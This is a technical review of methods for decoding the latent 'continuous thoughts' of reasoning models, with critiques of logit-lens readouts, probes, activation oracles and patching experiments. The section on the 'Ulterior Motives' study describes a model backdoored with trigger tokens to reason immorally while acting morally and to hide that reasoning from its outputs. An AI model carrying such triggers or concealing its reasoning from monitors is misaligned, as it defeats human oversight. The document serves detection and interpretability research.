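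The researchers tried generic prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", but got their best results by training a prompt of ten vectors for each layer to bring out the later token. With states from the middle layers, the model then gave the correct token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicted each token only from the one before it. If a state encodes "New" followed by "York", the logit lens would show "New" but not necessarily "York".

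This is good evidence that one vector can hold more than its next word, but its implications for continuous thoughts are limited in two ways. First, accuracy peaked at the middle layers, whereas Coconut feeds back the final-layer state, which is closer to the word the model is about to output. Second, GPT-J did the decoding, and it has already learned which words tend to follow "New". The word-pair baseline captures only a small part of that knowledge. Copying in a state from an unrelated sentence that also continues with "New" would show how much of the 48% comes from the state.

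### Ten tokens and 90% of the probability

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked how much probability the top ten tokens covered on grade-school maths problems. For the median problem, the top ten held at least 90% of the probability in Coconut on GPT-2, Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B and CODI on GPT-2. In CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, it took about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. They used ten tokens for all four models for consistency.

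These figures describe how concentrated the next-word distribution is. They don't mean that the readouts captured 90% of the thoughts in three models and much less in the fourth. In the example with four tokens, one token has 98% of the probability but doesn't reveal the coordinate in which the two thoughts differ. A readout with low coverage can still be useful, since Cywinski and colleagues could read intermediate results from another CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B.

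Dilgren and Wiegreffe, like Shen and colleagues, found that the top ten tokens seldom include operators such as + and ×. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's crossword problem, the readouts of Coconut's thoughts showed 30, 40 and 70, and the reader has to infer that 30 is 3 × 10 and that 70 is 30 + 40. This is easy when the problem has one obvious solution. It is much less reliable when several operations could produce the same number, or when the model has made a mistake and the reader has no correct solution to compare with.

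Numbers that span several tokens are also hard to read, because the lens scores single tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore let the first nonzero integer token stand for the whole number, so "5" can represent 0.5 and can't be distinguished from an actual 5. In a problem about harvesting 30% of 120 watermelons, Coconut's thought decoded to "30", which may have represented 30% but didn't match the reference solution, where the percentage is written as 30/100. For one analysis, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only the 460 of 1,319 test problems in which every number was unique and fit in a single token.

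When a number is missing from the top tokens, the model may not have computed it, or the lens may have displayed it incorrectly, and the token list alone isn't enough to tell which. One problem in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper asks how much someone earns in four weeks by recycling three cans at 2 cents and five bottles at 3 cents each week. The solution goes through 6, 15 and 21 to reach 84. Coconut answered correctly, but 21 was missing from its top tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model might have calculated (6 + 15) × 4 in one step without forming 21. They also note that "210" and "2100" appear, so the thought might contain 21 in a form that the lens displays incorrectly.

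### Switch, where the top token is always the exit tag

An extreme case comes from a larger model, Switch. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained this version of Qwen3-8B to control when it reasons silently. It writes ordinary text until it produces an entry tag, then feeds its final-layer states back in as Coconut does, and returns to text with an exit tag. They first taught it to place the tags around text where the next word was hard to predict, then gradually replaced that text with continuous thoughts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

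Switch's best version solved 79.3% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Coconut reached 46.6% on the same base model, and a model trained to write out its reasoning reached 80.6%. Switch still writes out most of its reasoning, using about 1,700 visible tokens per problem compared with about 10 for Coconut.

When Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the latent positions, the exit tag came first at every step. Its average probability hardly depended on whether the model went on to answer correctly:

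| Eventual answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.04% | 100.00% |
| Wrong | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.51% | 99.99% |

By the coverage standard, a single token describes these thoughts almost perfectly, yet it contains nothing about the problem and doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Unlike Coconut, Switch uses its token scores at latent positions to determine when to return to text. Training also kept the exit tag in the loss, always at a fixed distance from the entry tag. The model learned to exit as soon as it could, and the program had to force it to stay for at least four steps. The lens correctly shows that the model is ready to exit, but it doesn't show what the vector does in the meantime.

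At the first step, the top tokens below the exit tag were more varied and seemed to depend on the problem. On a trigonometry question, they included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". For correctly answered problems, all tokens other than the exit tag together held an average of 0.02% of the probability at that step, so a readout that hid tokens below 1% would have left these words out. The words may be a real trace of the problem, but Yang and colleagues give only this one example. They describe the decoding as qualitative and warn against treating it as a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning.

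To find out whether the thoughts matter, Yang and colleagues changed the vector that the model receives at every latent position. They report results for a diagnostic group of problems on which the unmodified model had used latent reasoning and answered correctly, so its accuracy there is 100% by construction. The last column gives the number of correct answers if the group contained 21 problems:

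| Vector the model received | Accuracy | Correct out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state | 100% | 21 |
| Random vector of the same length | 90.5% | 19 |
| None, latent step skipped | 81.0% | 17 |
| Zero vector | 33.3% | 7 |

The group seems likely to have contained about 21 problems, though the paper doesn't give its size. 21 is the smallest number that produces all three percentages, but larger groups could also produce them. The accuracies for the unrestricted set (42% with the zero vector, 70% with skipping and 72% with random vectors) are all possible with a sample of 50 problems. At the rates reported for this training run, the model would solve about 20 of 50 problems with latent reasoning, compared with nearly 200 of all 500.

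Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs "problem-specific, causally important computation". The drop from 21 correct answers to 7 is convincing evidence, even in a small group, that a zero vector badly disrupts the model. But a zero vector gives the first layer no direction to process, and the model never received such an input in training. The damage could come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of information about the problem.

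The random vector is a better test of problem-specific content because it keeps practically nothing of the original state except its length. Qwen3-8B's states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given state, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. Yang and colleagues suggest that it preserves "local geometry", but it is hard to see what geometry would survive. Since 19 of 21 answers stayed correct without the model's own state, most of them didn't depend on what that state contained.

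The latent positions might still be useful, because even with a random input the model can attend to the question and do some computation there. Yang and colleagues point out that skipping the step lowered accuracy by 19.0 points, twice the 9.5 points lost with a random vector. In a group of 21, however, that is four wrong answers versus two, which could easily be chance.

They also conclude that the useful work takes place in a single transition on entering latent mode, partly because the exit tag is so probable at every later step. But a high probability for the exit tag doesn't show that the model has stopped working, because a state that predicts the tag with near certainty can also hold a lot of other information. They report 53.0% accuracy when the model may leave after one step and 70.0% when it has to stay for four, which would be surprising if the later steps did nothing. However,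 the two figures come from checkpoints at different stages of training, so comparing them can't settle whether the later steps contribute.

### The same method with readable and unreadable thoughts

The training data can also determine whether the top tokens make sense. *KAVA* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) extends CODI, which compares student and teacher at a single token, by also training the keys and values at the latent positions to match those of the teacher's written solution. The model updates its 24 continuous thoughts together in three passes. If the written solution has more than 24 tokens, the method keeps only some of its keys and values, selected separately for each layer and attention head.

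Kuzina and colleagues trained the model on two versions of the same maths problems, one with solutions written only as equations and the other with solutions in ordinary sentences. They then decoded the model's thoughts on a question about two televisions that cost $650 each, with a 25% discount on the total.

After KAVA was trained on equations, the top tokens of its first six thoughts were "650", "*", "2", "=", "130" and "0", which together make 650 × 2 = 1300, with the result split over two thoughts. The lens can therefore show operators, so their rarity in Coconut and CODI is not due to a built-in limit of the lens. KAVA has enough thoughts to follow an equation almost token by token, and its training encourages this.

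Even here, the top token alone would mislead. The next result in the teacher's solution, 325, appears only as the second-ranked token at the fifteenth thought, behind an equals sign. The second-ranked tokens at the beginning include "2" and "650" in the opposite order, as if the thoughts also held the equivalent 2 × 650. In written reasoning, the first token settles which order the model follows. Kuzina and colleagues note that nothing in the latent reasoning explicitly makes that choice, and the model still reached the correct answer of 975.

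The model trained on sentences also answered 975, but its thoughts decoded to "total", "of", "of" and "0", then eight dollar signs, then "discount" three times. The Llama 3.2 1B version scored almost as well on GSM8k after training on sentences (55.7%) as after training on equations (56.5%), although someone who saw only this list might conclude that the model was hardly calculating. The gap was wider for two other base models, at 2.5 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 5.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, but accuracy did not collapse in any of them as readability did.

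Kuzina and colleagues suspect that the discarded keys and values explain the difference. Equations are short, so nearly everything fits into 24 thoughts and each thought can correspond to one token. Sentences are longer, and the training target for a single thought may combine keys and values from several words. This explanation is plausible but untested. The wording of the solutions could also matter, since a dollar sign is a likely next token at many points in a solution about prices. Training on equations with far fewer than 24 thoughts would help separate the two explanations, because the method would have to discard keys and values even though the solutions contained no sentences.

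### What a trained probe can find

A *linear probe* tests a vector for one property that the researcher has chosen. It learns a weight for each coordinate and adds up the weighted values, much as a token's logit is computed with the weights in its row of W_U. In the example with four tokens, a probe with the weights (0, 0, 1) would separate h₁ from h₂.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) used probes to look for harmful reasoning in a Coconut model built on GPT-2. Ramjee trained the model on 10,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and added two trigger tokens. With the first trigger alone, the model learned to reason immorally but act morally. The second trigger made the action immoral too, but only when the first was also present. In tests, the model acted morally 94.2% of the time with no trigger and 91.7% with only the first, and immorally 87.6%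 of the time with both.

For each of six continuous thoughts, Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second, where the outputs differ. Ramjee then tested whether each probe could also distinguish runs with only the first trigger from runs with none, where the outputs look alike. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first thought and fell at every step to 58.3% at the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee interprets this as the model forming a plan early and then suppressing it.

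The early thoughts clearly contain something that the outputs don't reveal, but it is less certain that this is immoral reasoning. In both the training pair and the test pair, the two sets of runs differ in whether the prompt contained the first trigger. A probe that had only learned to detect a trace of that token would also score well, and its accuracy would also fall as the trace faded. A third trigger with no effect on the reasoning would be a useful comparison. The decline in accuracy also doesn't prove that the information disappears. By the sixth thought, the probe may have learned to detect the coming action, which wouldn't help when both sets of runs end in moral actions. Ramjee did not decode the thoughts into words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a logit lens would have missed the signal.

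### Readers that answer in sentences

A probe requires the researcher to know what to look for. Some newer methods train a language model to describe a vector in sentences, so the output isn't limited to single tokens or to answering one fixed question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an oracle model that receives another model's hidden states and a question about them. The prompt contains a placeholder for each vector, and the method adds the vector to the oracle's hidden state at that position. The oracle's training tasks include classifying the source text, predicting the tokens before or after the vector, and answering questions about hidden instructions.

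An answer from such an oracle can still leave out something the vector contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent from the vector, just as a number missing from the top ten tokens may still be represented there.

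Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a way to measure what a description leaves out. One language model turns a hidden state into a text, and another tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. They train the two together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

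FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector. In the four-token example, the printed lists for h₁ and h₂ differ only by tiny amounts in probability. A reconstructor given only the order of the tokens would have the same best guess for both vectors, their average (2, 0, 0), which has an FVE of 0 even though the top token would still have 98% of the probability.

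The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, and the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the vector from the edited text, and pushed the model's state in the corresponding direction. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that influences the output.

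The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. These patterns help little with continuous thoughts about arithmetic, where the detail that matters is usually a single number and the neighbouring thought may hold a different step of the calculation. The autoencoders were also fitted to middle-to-late layers on ordinary text, so a continuous thought would be off-distribution for them, as it is for a tuned lens fitted to text.

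A fluent reader can also add content of its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model could solve existing tests of such readers using the conversation transcript but not the hidden states. According to the same work, readers' outputs often reflect their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. In its own experiments, the 2026 paper compared an activation oracle and an autoencoder on the same activations, and their answers shared only a minority of their concepts. They may have picked up different parts of the vector, or each may have added some of its own content.

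For continuous thoughts, this risk is greatest when the reader can do the calculation. Suppose a thought in the yogurt problem contains the 2 and the 30 from the question but not their product. A reader asked for the intermediate result could multiply them and answer 60, even if the model being studied never did. Giving the reader only those two numbers as text would show how readily it produces 60 without the vector.

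## Checking a readable result against controls

A fluent describer can do the calculation itself, and so can a person who searches a table of decoded tokens for a solution they already know. The crossword problem gives 10 minutes per crossword, 5 minutes per sudoku, 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing any two of these four numbers gives 14 different positive whole numbers from 2 to 80. Someone who finds one of these results in a readout can always write a step that would explain it. Controls measure how often such a match appears when the explanation is wrong.

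### How a sensible readout can arise by accident

The chance of a match grows with the number of places searched. Suppose a particular number has a 2% chance of entering the top ten at any one position, for reasons unrelated to the problem. If an analyst looks at seven positions, the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

If the analyst also looks at 12 layers, there are 84 lists, and the chance becomes

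1 − 0.98⁸⁴ ≈ 82%

Neighbouring layers and positions have similar states, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a number found by searching 84 lists needs much stronger support than one found at a layer and position chosen in advance.

Numbers in the question can also produce matches. Every latent position can attend to the question, and language models often repeat numbers they have just read. In an arithmetic problem those numbers are also the operands, so a "10" in the readout might be a value the model is about to multiply or just a number copied from the question.

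Training on written solutions can also produce readable numbers. A model that has learned to write "30" early in its solution to the crossword problem will tend to favour "30" soon after the question, whether or not it feeds any vector back. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how much this training helps by itself. On the ProsQA graph puzzles, a GPT-2 model trained only to answer immediately scored 76.0%. They trained another GPT-2 model to answer immediately, to write out its reasoning, and to use Coconut's continuous thoughts. This model scored 94.2% both when it answered immediately and when it used the thoughts, so it didn't need the thoughts to apply what it had learned from the solutions.

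### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced inspection by eye with a search that works backwards from the answer. It takes the top ten tokens at each thought and looks for the two numbers that produce the answer, then for the numbers that produce those, and so on. Operands must appear at an earlier position than their result. The search ignores operators, which the readouts rarely show, and succeeds only if it finds every step.

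In Coconut's readouts for the crossword problem, the search starts from 70, which requires 30 and 40. The top token at vector 4 is 40, and 5 and 8 rank second and third at vector 3. The top token at vector 1 is 30, and 3 and 10 rank second and third at vector 0. The readouts therefore contain the whole solution in a workable order.

They ran the search on 1,194 GSM8K problems, each with between one and ten valid solutions. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the reference solution in 54% of cases and at least one valid solution in 65%. The figure rose to 93% when they also let the search take operands from the question. This change made a much larger difference for the other three models, Coconut on Llama and CODI on both GPT-2 and Llama. The search found a solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use operands from the question, but only 8% to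 17% when it couldn't.

For those three models, the search mostly confirms intermediate results. The operands may reach the calculation directly from the question through attention, without appearing in a thought. But the allowance also makes the test easier. A two-step solution usually needs only one number from the thoughts, and a one-step solution may need none, because its operands are in the question and its result is the answer.

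As a chance baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with operands from the question allowed. Ten tokens per position are therefore not enough to spell out an arbitrary solution.

The baseline is a weaker control for the effect of the question's numbers. The numbers in the crossword question include every starting operand of the real solution, but they do little to help the search find a solution borrowed from a problem about 12 shelves of 9 books. Borrowed solutions also tend to end in a different answer, and the published algorithm rejects any solution whose answer is missing from the top ten at the answer position. If that rule applied to the baseline, many borrowed solutions would have failed before the search examined any thoughts. A closer comparison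 would pair the crossword numbers wrongly, as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15, and search for 80 and 15 in the same way as for 30 and 40.

When the model's answer was wrong, the search still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she received $5 a week for 8 weeks and ended with $100. Coconut answered 140 instead of 60. Its readouts contain 40 and 100, and 60 appears further down the list at the answer position, so the search succeeds. The model seems to have added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

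The answer rule creates part of the gap between right and wrong answers, which makes the gap weaker evidence that the readable numbers matter. The rule requires the correct answer to be in the top ten at the answer position, so right answers pass automatically. Only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers passed, so the search rejected about half of them regardless of what the thoughts contained. Among the wrong answers that passed, the search must have succeeded for between 43% and 77%, depending on the model, which is much closer to the rate for right answers.

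Recovery also fell as solutions got longer. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, it dropped from 99% with two steps to 38% with five. For CODI on GPT-2, it dropped from 85% to 20%. Longer solutions have more numbers to find, but that explains only part of the drop. If CODI showed each intermediate result with an independent probability of 85%, all four results of a five-step solution would appear 52% of the time, compared with the observed 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models have a limited capacity for longer solutions.

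The search can also be too strict. In a problem that totals three people's crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut's thoughts show 36 and 46 but never 76. The model may have added all three numbers at once, which is valid but not on the list of known solutions.

### Changing a number in the question

If a thought represents 10 × 3, changing the 3 in the question to 6 should change its readout from 30 to 60. A fixed default token would stay the same, and a number copied from the question would become 6. Changing the 3 to 4 would be a poor test because the expected result, 40, is already in the readout as the time spent on sudokus.

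Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method on this idea, for cases with no known solution to search for. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each thought as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. For each candidate calculation, it changes one number in the question at a time, up to three times, and checks whether the readout changes to the predicted value. It then links the verified steps backwards from the model's answer.

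Their worked example concerns Ali, who has 22 medals, and Izzy, who has 5 fewer. Together they have 10 times fewer medals than the organisers gave out. CODI on Llama showed 17 at vector 2, which could be 22 − 5 or 22 + 5 − 10:

| Change in the question | Prediction from 22 − 5 | Prediction from 22 + 5 − 10 | Number at vector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
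| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The readout follows 22 − 5 every time. The other calculation passes once, because the first change doesn't distinguish between the two.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% figure is generous, because 22 + 5 − 10 in the medal example would count as verified under that standard. The strictest version can reject a genuine step if the model makes a mistake on the altered question. When 5 became 6, the total should have been 38, but vector 4 showed 40 and the model answered 400. The readout matched the model's own mistake, which is more impressive than matching the correct solution.

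These percentages come from the model with the most favourable results. Coconut on Llama scored up to 49 percentage points lower. For wrong answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the verified share fell by up to 62 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on those problems and is then more likely to miscalculate.

A verified solution can also leave out part of what the readouts show. In the medal problem, 39, the total held by the two friends, is already the highest-ranked whole number at vector 1, before 17 appears at vector 2. When 22 in the problem is changed to 23, this early 39 changes to 41, as the correct total should. The method found no calculation that would produce 39 at vector 1, so it left that readout out and used the 39 at vector 4. The solution therefore puts 17 before 39, a natural order that the thoughts don't quite follow.

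Changing the question affects both the readout and the answer, so the test shows only that the readout depends on the right numbers in the right way. The model could still compute its answer without using the decoded steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither of their methods shows that it uses them.

### Readable results without feedback

Aswal and colleagues asked whether a model needs continuous thoughts to produce such readouts. Their main control follows Coconut's format and training stages but replaces the thoughts with learned pause tokens. A pause token is the same vector for every problem, so any problem-specific number in the readout must come from computation at that position and what it attends to, not from a state fed back as input.

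They also trained a Coconut model with a mixed curriculum, in which 30% of the training steps used a stage other than the current one. For comparison, they placed thought positions in a GPT-2 model trained only to write out solutions and in the original GPT-2 without fine-tuning. They applied the logit lens at the thought positions of every model and counted how often a readout contained an intermediate result from the reference solution. They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B:

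| Model | Correct answers, GPT-2 (%) | Readouts with a result, GPT-2 (%) | Correct answers, Llama (%) | Readouts with a result, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Written solutions | 41.9 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 27.4 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 62.1 | 26.8 | 58.2 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 45.4 | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 30.8 | 42.1 | 51.7 | 9.0 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 30.2 |

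On GPT-2, the pause-token model had the most readable positions but solved the fewest problems of the fine-tuned models. On Llama, the Coconut model with the mixed curriculum solved more than half the problems, though only 9% of its readouts showed intermediate results. A high rate of readable results is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

The original Llama model had no training on these problems, yet its readouts contained intermediate results as often as CODI's. It may be able to do some easy first steps, or it may be repeating numbers from the question that happen to match a result. Comparing the same readouts with the results of other problems would show how many matches to expect by chance. The original GPT-2 almost never produced a match, so each base model needs its own control.

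The comparison between pause tokens and CODI needs some care, because the percentages in the table average over all seven positions. CODI concentrates its readable results at every other one:

| Readouts with a result, GPT-2 (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
| Written solutions | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
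| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Pause tokens | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 |

CODI shows a result at its readable positions more often than the pause-token control does, but pause tokens alone still produce a readable result about six times in ten.

Readable and unreadable positions alternate in CODI, in the model trained on written solutions, and in Coconut, where the peaks are shifted by one position. Aswal and colleagues conclude that CODI's training method can't be the cause. Their results don't rule out feedback, however, because the pause-token model, which certainly has no feedback, doesn't alternate. Running the written-solution model with pause tokens at the thought positions would help settle whether feedback causes the alternation.

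The pattern also varies between models trained by the same method. The Coconut model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained on GPT-2 lacks it. In the CODI model that Aswal and colleagues trained on Llama, the peaks came at positions 0, 3 and 6. Position 2, which was readable in Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model, showed a result in only 0.8% of readouts. An analyst who assumed that results appear at fixed positions would have missed nearly all of them in one of these models.

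Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts follow the order of the written solution, with the first thought showing the first result, the second thought the second result, and so on. For CODI on GPT-2, agreement fell from 63.9% at the first thought to 15.3% at the third, 3.2% at the fifth and 0.2% at the seventh. They saw a decline in every model and take it as evidence against an ordered scratchpad.

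It is weak evidence, because much of the decline comes from the counting method. A three-step problem has no seventh result to match. CODI also leaves a gap after each result, so its second result usually appears at the third vector, where only the third result would count as a match. In the yogurt problem, 60 and 15 appear in the correct order, but the 15 counts as a miss. A fairer test would ignore the gaps and check whether the results first appear in the right order. The early 39 in the medal problem suggests that some thoughts would fail that test too.

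### The search pattern in graph puzzles

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's behaviour on ProsQA as a breadth-first search, with several branches open after the first thought and fewer after the second. Aswal and colleagues repeated the Hao group's procedure on the whole test set. They made each model resume writing after a given number of thoughts and compared the probabilities of the possible next categories.

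Both Coconut and the pause-token model reproduced the pattern. In Coconut, the most likely candidate was on a path to the right answer in 65.1% of puzzles after one thought and 92.9% after four. With pause tokens, the figures were 64.9% and 97.3%. The probabilities also became more concentrated in both models. The Coconut model trained with the mixed curriculum also fed its states back, but its figure fell from 90.7% to 70.9%. How the model was trained seems to matter more here than whether it feeds its states back.

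The measurements look even less like a search because the original GPT-2 ranked a correct branch first in 81.3% of puzzles before any thought, although it couldn't solve them. Correct branches may be easier to guess from the text, perhaps because the puzzles mention them more often. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found such a shortcut in a related dataset, PrOntoQA, where choosing the category with the largest number of immediate parent categories at each step up the hierarchy always leads to the answer.

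After one thought, Coconut also gave the candidates a combined probability that rounds to 0.00. The apparent uncertainty between branches describes how that tiny probability was divided, so it can't show that the model represented several branches as likely next steps.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the same claim by projecting the thoughts directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut's method and sorted the categories in each puzzle into four groups: the correct next one, neighbours on wrong paths, the final answer, and everything else. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category ranked highest at the early steps, and the final answer ranked highest only at the end. In Coconut, the final answer ranked highest from the first reading, before the model had received any thought as input.

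Coconut scored 99.0% with its six thoughts and 96.6% with only the question. The readout is therefore fairly accurate here: the model had usually found the answer while reading the question, and the thoughts repeated it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion about the probabilities that Hao and colleagues published, where the leading candidate after the first thought is the final answer.

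This analysis scales the shares to add up to 100% across the categories in the puzzle, leaving out all other tokens. In the example readouts that Aswal and colleagues give for their own Coconut model, the top token at every thought is the marker that introduces the answer. An ordinary top-1 readout would show only that marker, much as Switch's readouts show its exit tag, and the puzzle's categories might together have very little probability.

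Seventeen of the 500 puzzles may be different, because Coconut got them right with the thoughts and wrong without them. In these cases, the final answer's share was only about 25% to 35%, so the model was less sure from the question alone. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think the thoughts might reinforce an answer that starts out weak, but 17 puzzles are too few to say much about how.

### Small models that need their thoughts

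Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models from random weights on a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of just 40 tokens. The models learned to predict the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on:

| Accuracy (%) | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
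| Without thoughts | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

The two-layer model depends on its thoughts, and its readouts change as it works through a puzzle. At each intermediate step, the correct next category has the largest share of the readout, and neighbours on wrong paths keep a substantial part of the rest. Hao and colleagues expected this sort of readout from Coconut. First training the model to write out its solutions did not by itself remove the pattern.

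Depth is a plausible explanation. A two-layer network can follow only a short stretch of the path in one pass, so it must feed its result back and continue. A 12-layer network has enough layers to follow much more of the path, or to find a shortcut, while it reads the question. In the deeper models, unrelated categories dominated the readouts and the final answer appeared early. The 12-layer model's low accuracy shows that its shortcut worked poorly.

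The small models differ from the fine-tuned GPT-2 in their starting weights, vocabulary, puzzles and training targets, so we can't attribute the contrast between them to pretraining alone. The difference in targets especially affects what the lens reads. Coconut's usual training doesn't reward any particular word at a thought, but the small models learn to name the next category after each one. The lens therefore reads a prediction that training has shaped, as it does on ordinary text. The spread over neighbours shows that the model is uncertain about the next category, but not whether it goes on to explore each of them.

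### Why both results can hold

The two sets of findings on arithmetic seem to conflict. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that the readouts are not arbitrary, because they match the given problem far better than other problems and usually change as predicted when its numbers change. Aswal and colleagues show that a model without feedback can also produce such readouts, so they are not specific to feedback.

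Both would be true of a pause-token model working on the crossword problem. At each pause, its layers could attend to the 10 and the 3 in the question and compute 30, and the logit lens would show "30". If someone changed the 3 to 6, the lens would show "60", so the model would pass the changed-number test without ever feeding a vector back. The two results don't contradict each other, because the test compares two questions given to one model, while the pause-token control compares two models given the same question.

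Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that continuous-thought models probably solve elementary maths problems much as models with written reasoning do, by working out intermediate results and combining them. This is reasonable, but they caution that the intermediate results may be readable because the models were trained on written solutions. The pause-token model gives another reason for caution. On GPT-2, it showed intermediate results more often than Coconut but solved fewer problems, so a model can evidently have the right numbers available without combining them well.

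Two models can show the same number in their readouts for different reasons. Coconut might compute 30 once and pass it on in the next thought, while the pause-token model computes it afresh at each position. The lens can't tell these possibilities apart, so similar readouts don't show that Coconut's feedback does nothing. Aswal and colleagues' confidence intervals also reflect variation between test problems, not between training runs, and the differences between CODI models on Llama suggest that runs can vary a lot.

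An obvious next experiment is to apply the changed-number test to the pause-token models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have released their code, and Aswal and colleagues have released their trained models. If the pause-token models passed as often as Coconut, even a verified solution would provide no evidence about feedback. If they passed much less often, the test would be detecting something that simply counting readable results misses.

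### A minimum set of controls

Before looking at any readouts, an analyst should fix the layer, the positions, the number of tokens and the rule for a match, or else report every combination tried. The following comparisons then cover the main ways in which a reading such as "this thought contains 30" can go wrong:

| Comparison | Result that would weaken the reading |
|---|---|
| Search for solutions to other problems of the same length | They turn up nearly as often as the real one |
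| Search for false solutions using the same question's numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 | 80 and 15 appear as often as 30 and 40 |
| Change each number in the question, choosing values for which rival calculations predict different results | "30" stays, or changes to a value that fits a rival calculation |
| Read the base model before fine-tuning, and a model trained only on written solutions, at matching positions | They show "30" just as often |
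| Train a model with pause tokens on the same curriculum | It shows "30" just as often, so feedback can't take the credit |
| Let the model answer without its thoughts | Accuracy hardly changes, so the decoded steps don't explain the answers |

The searches, the changed questions and the test without thoughts need only the model under study. The pause-token control takes the most compute because it requires new training, preferably several runs. An analyst can skip it when claiming only that the number is present at that position, but needs it to claim that the number is there because the model feeds its thoughts back.

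## Testing whether the model uses the decoded content

In the crossword problem, a thought might decode to "30" and pass every control even though later positions recompute 10 times 3 and never use the 30 in the thought.

*Patching* can show whether the model uses the decoded content. The analyst replaces one vector partway through a run, lets the model continue, and compares the answers. If replacing a vector that decodes to 16 with one that decodes to 30 changes the answer as the arithmetic predicts, the model is using something in the vector that accompanies the decoded number.

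### Predicting the answer before patching

In the team problem from Cywinski and colleagues, the numbers 3, 5 and 2 give intermediate values of 8 and 16, and a final answer of 8 + 16 = 24. The fifth vector decodes to 16.

Suppose the replacement, or *donor*, comes from a problem with the numbers 4, 6 and 3, whose steps are 10, 30 and 40. If the model takes its second intermediate result from the fifth vector and the first from elsewhere, it should now answer 8 + 30 = 38. This prediction is useful because 38 is the answer to neither problem. An answer of 40 would suggest that the vector contains the donor problem's final answer.

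A second donor vector should decode to the same value as the original vector. A problem with the numbers 2, 2 and 4 gives 4, 16 and 20, so its fifth vector should also decode to 16, and swapping it in should leave the answer at 24. If the answer changes, either swapping vectors does damage by itself or the vector contains more than the 16.

| Vector in fifth place | Answer if the model uses the decoded value | Answer if it ignores the vector |
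|---|---|---|
| its own (16) | 24 | 24 |
| donor with the same value (16) | 24 | 24 |
| donor with a different value (30) | 38 | 24 |
| random vector | often wrong, but rarely 38 | 24 |

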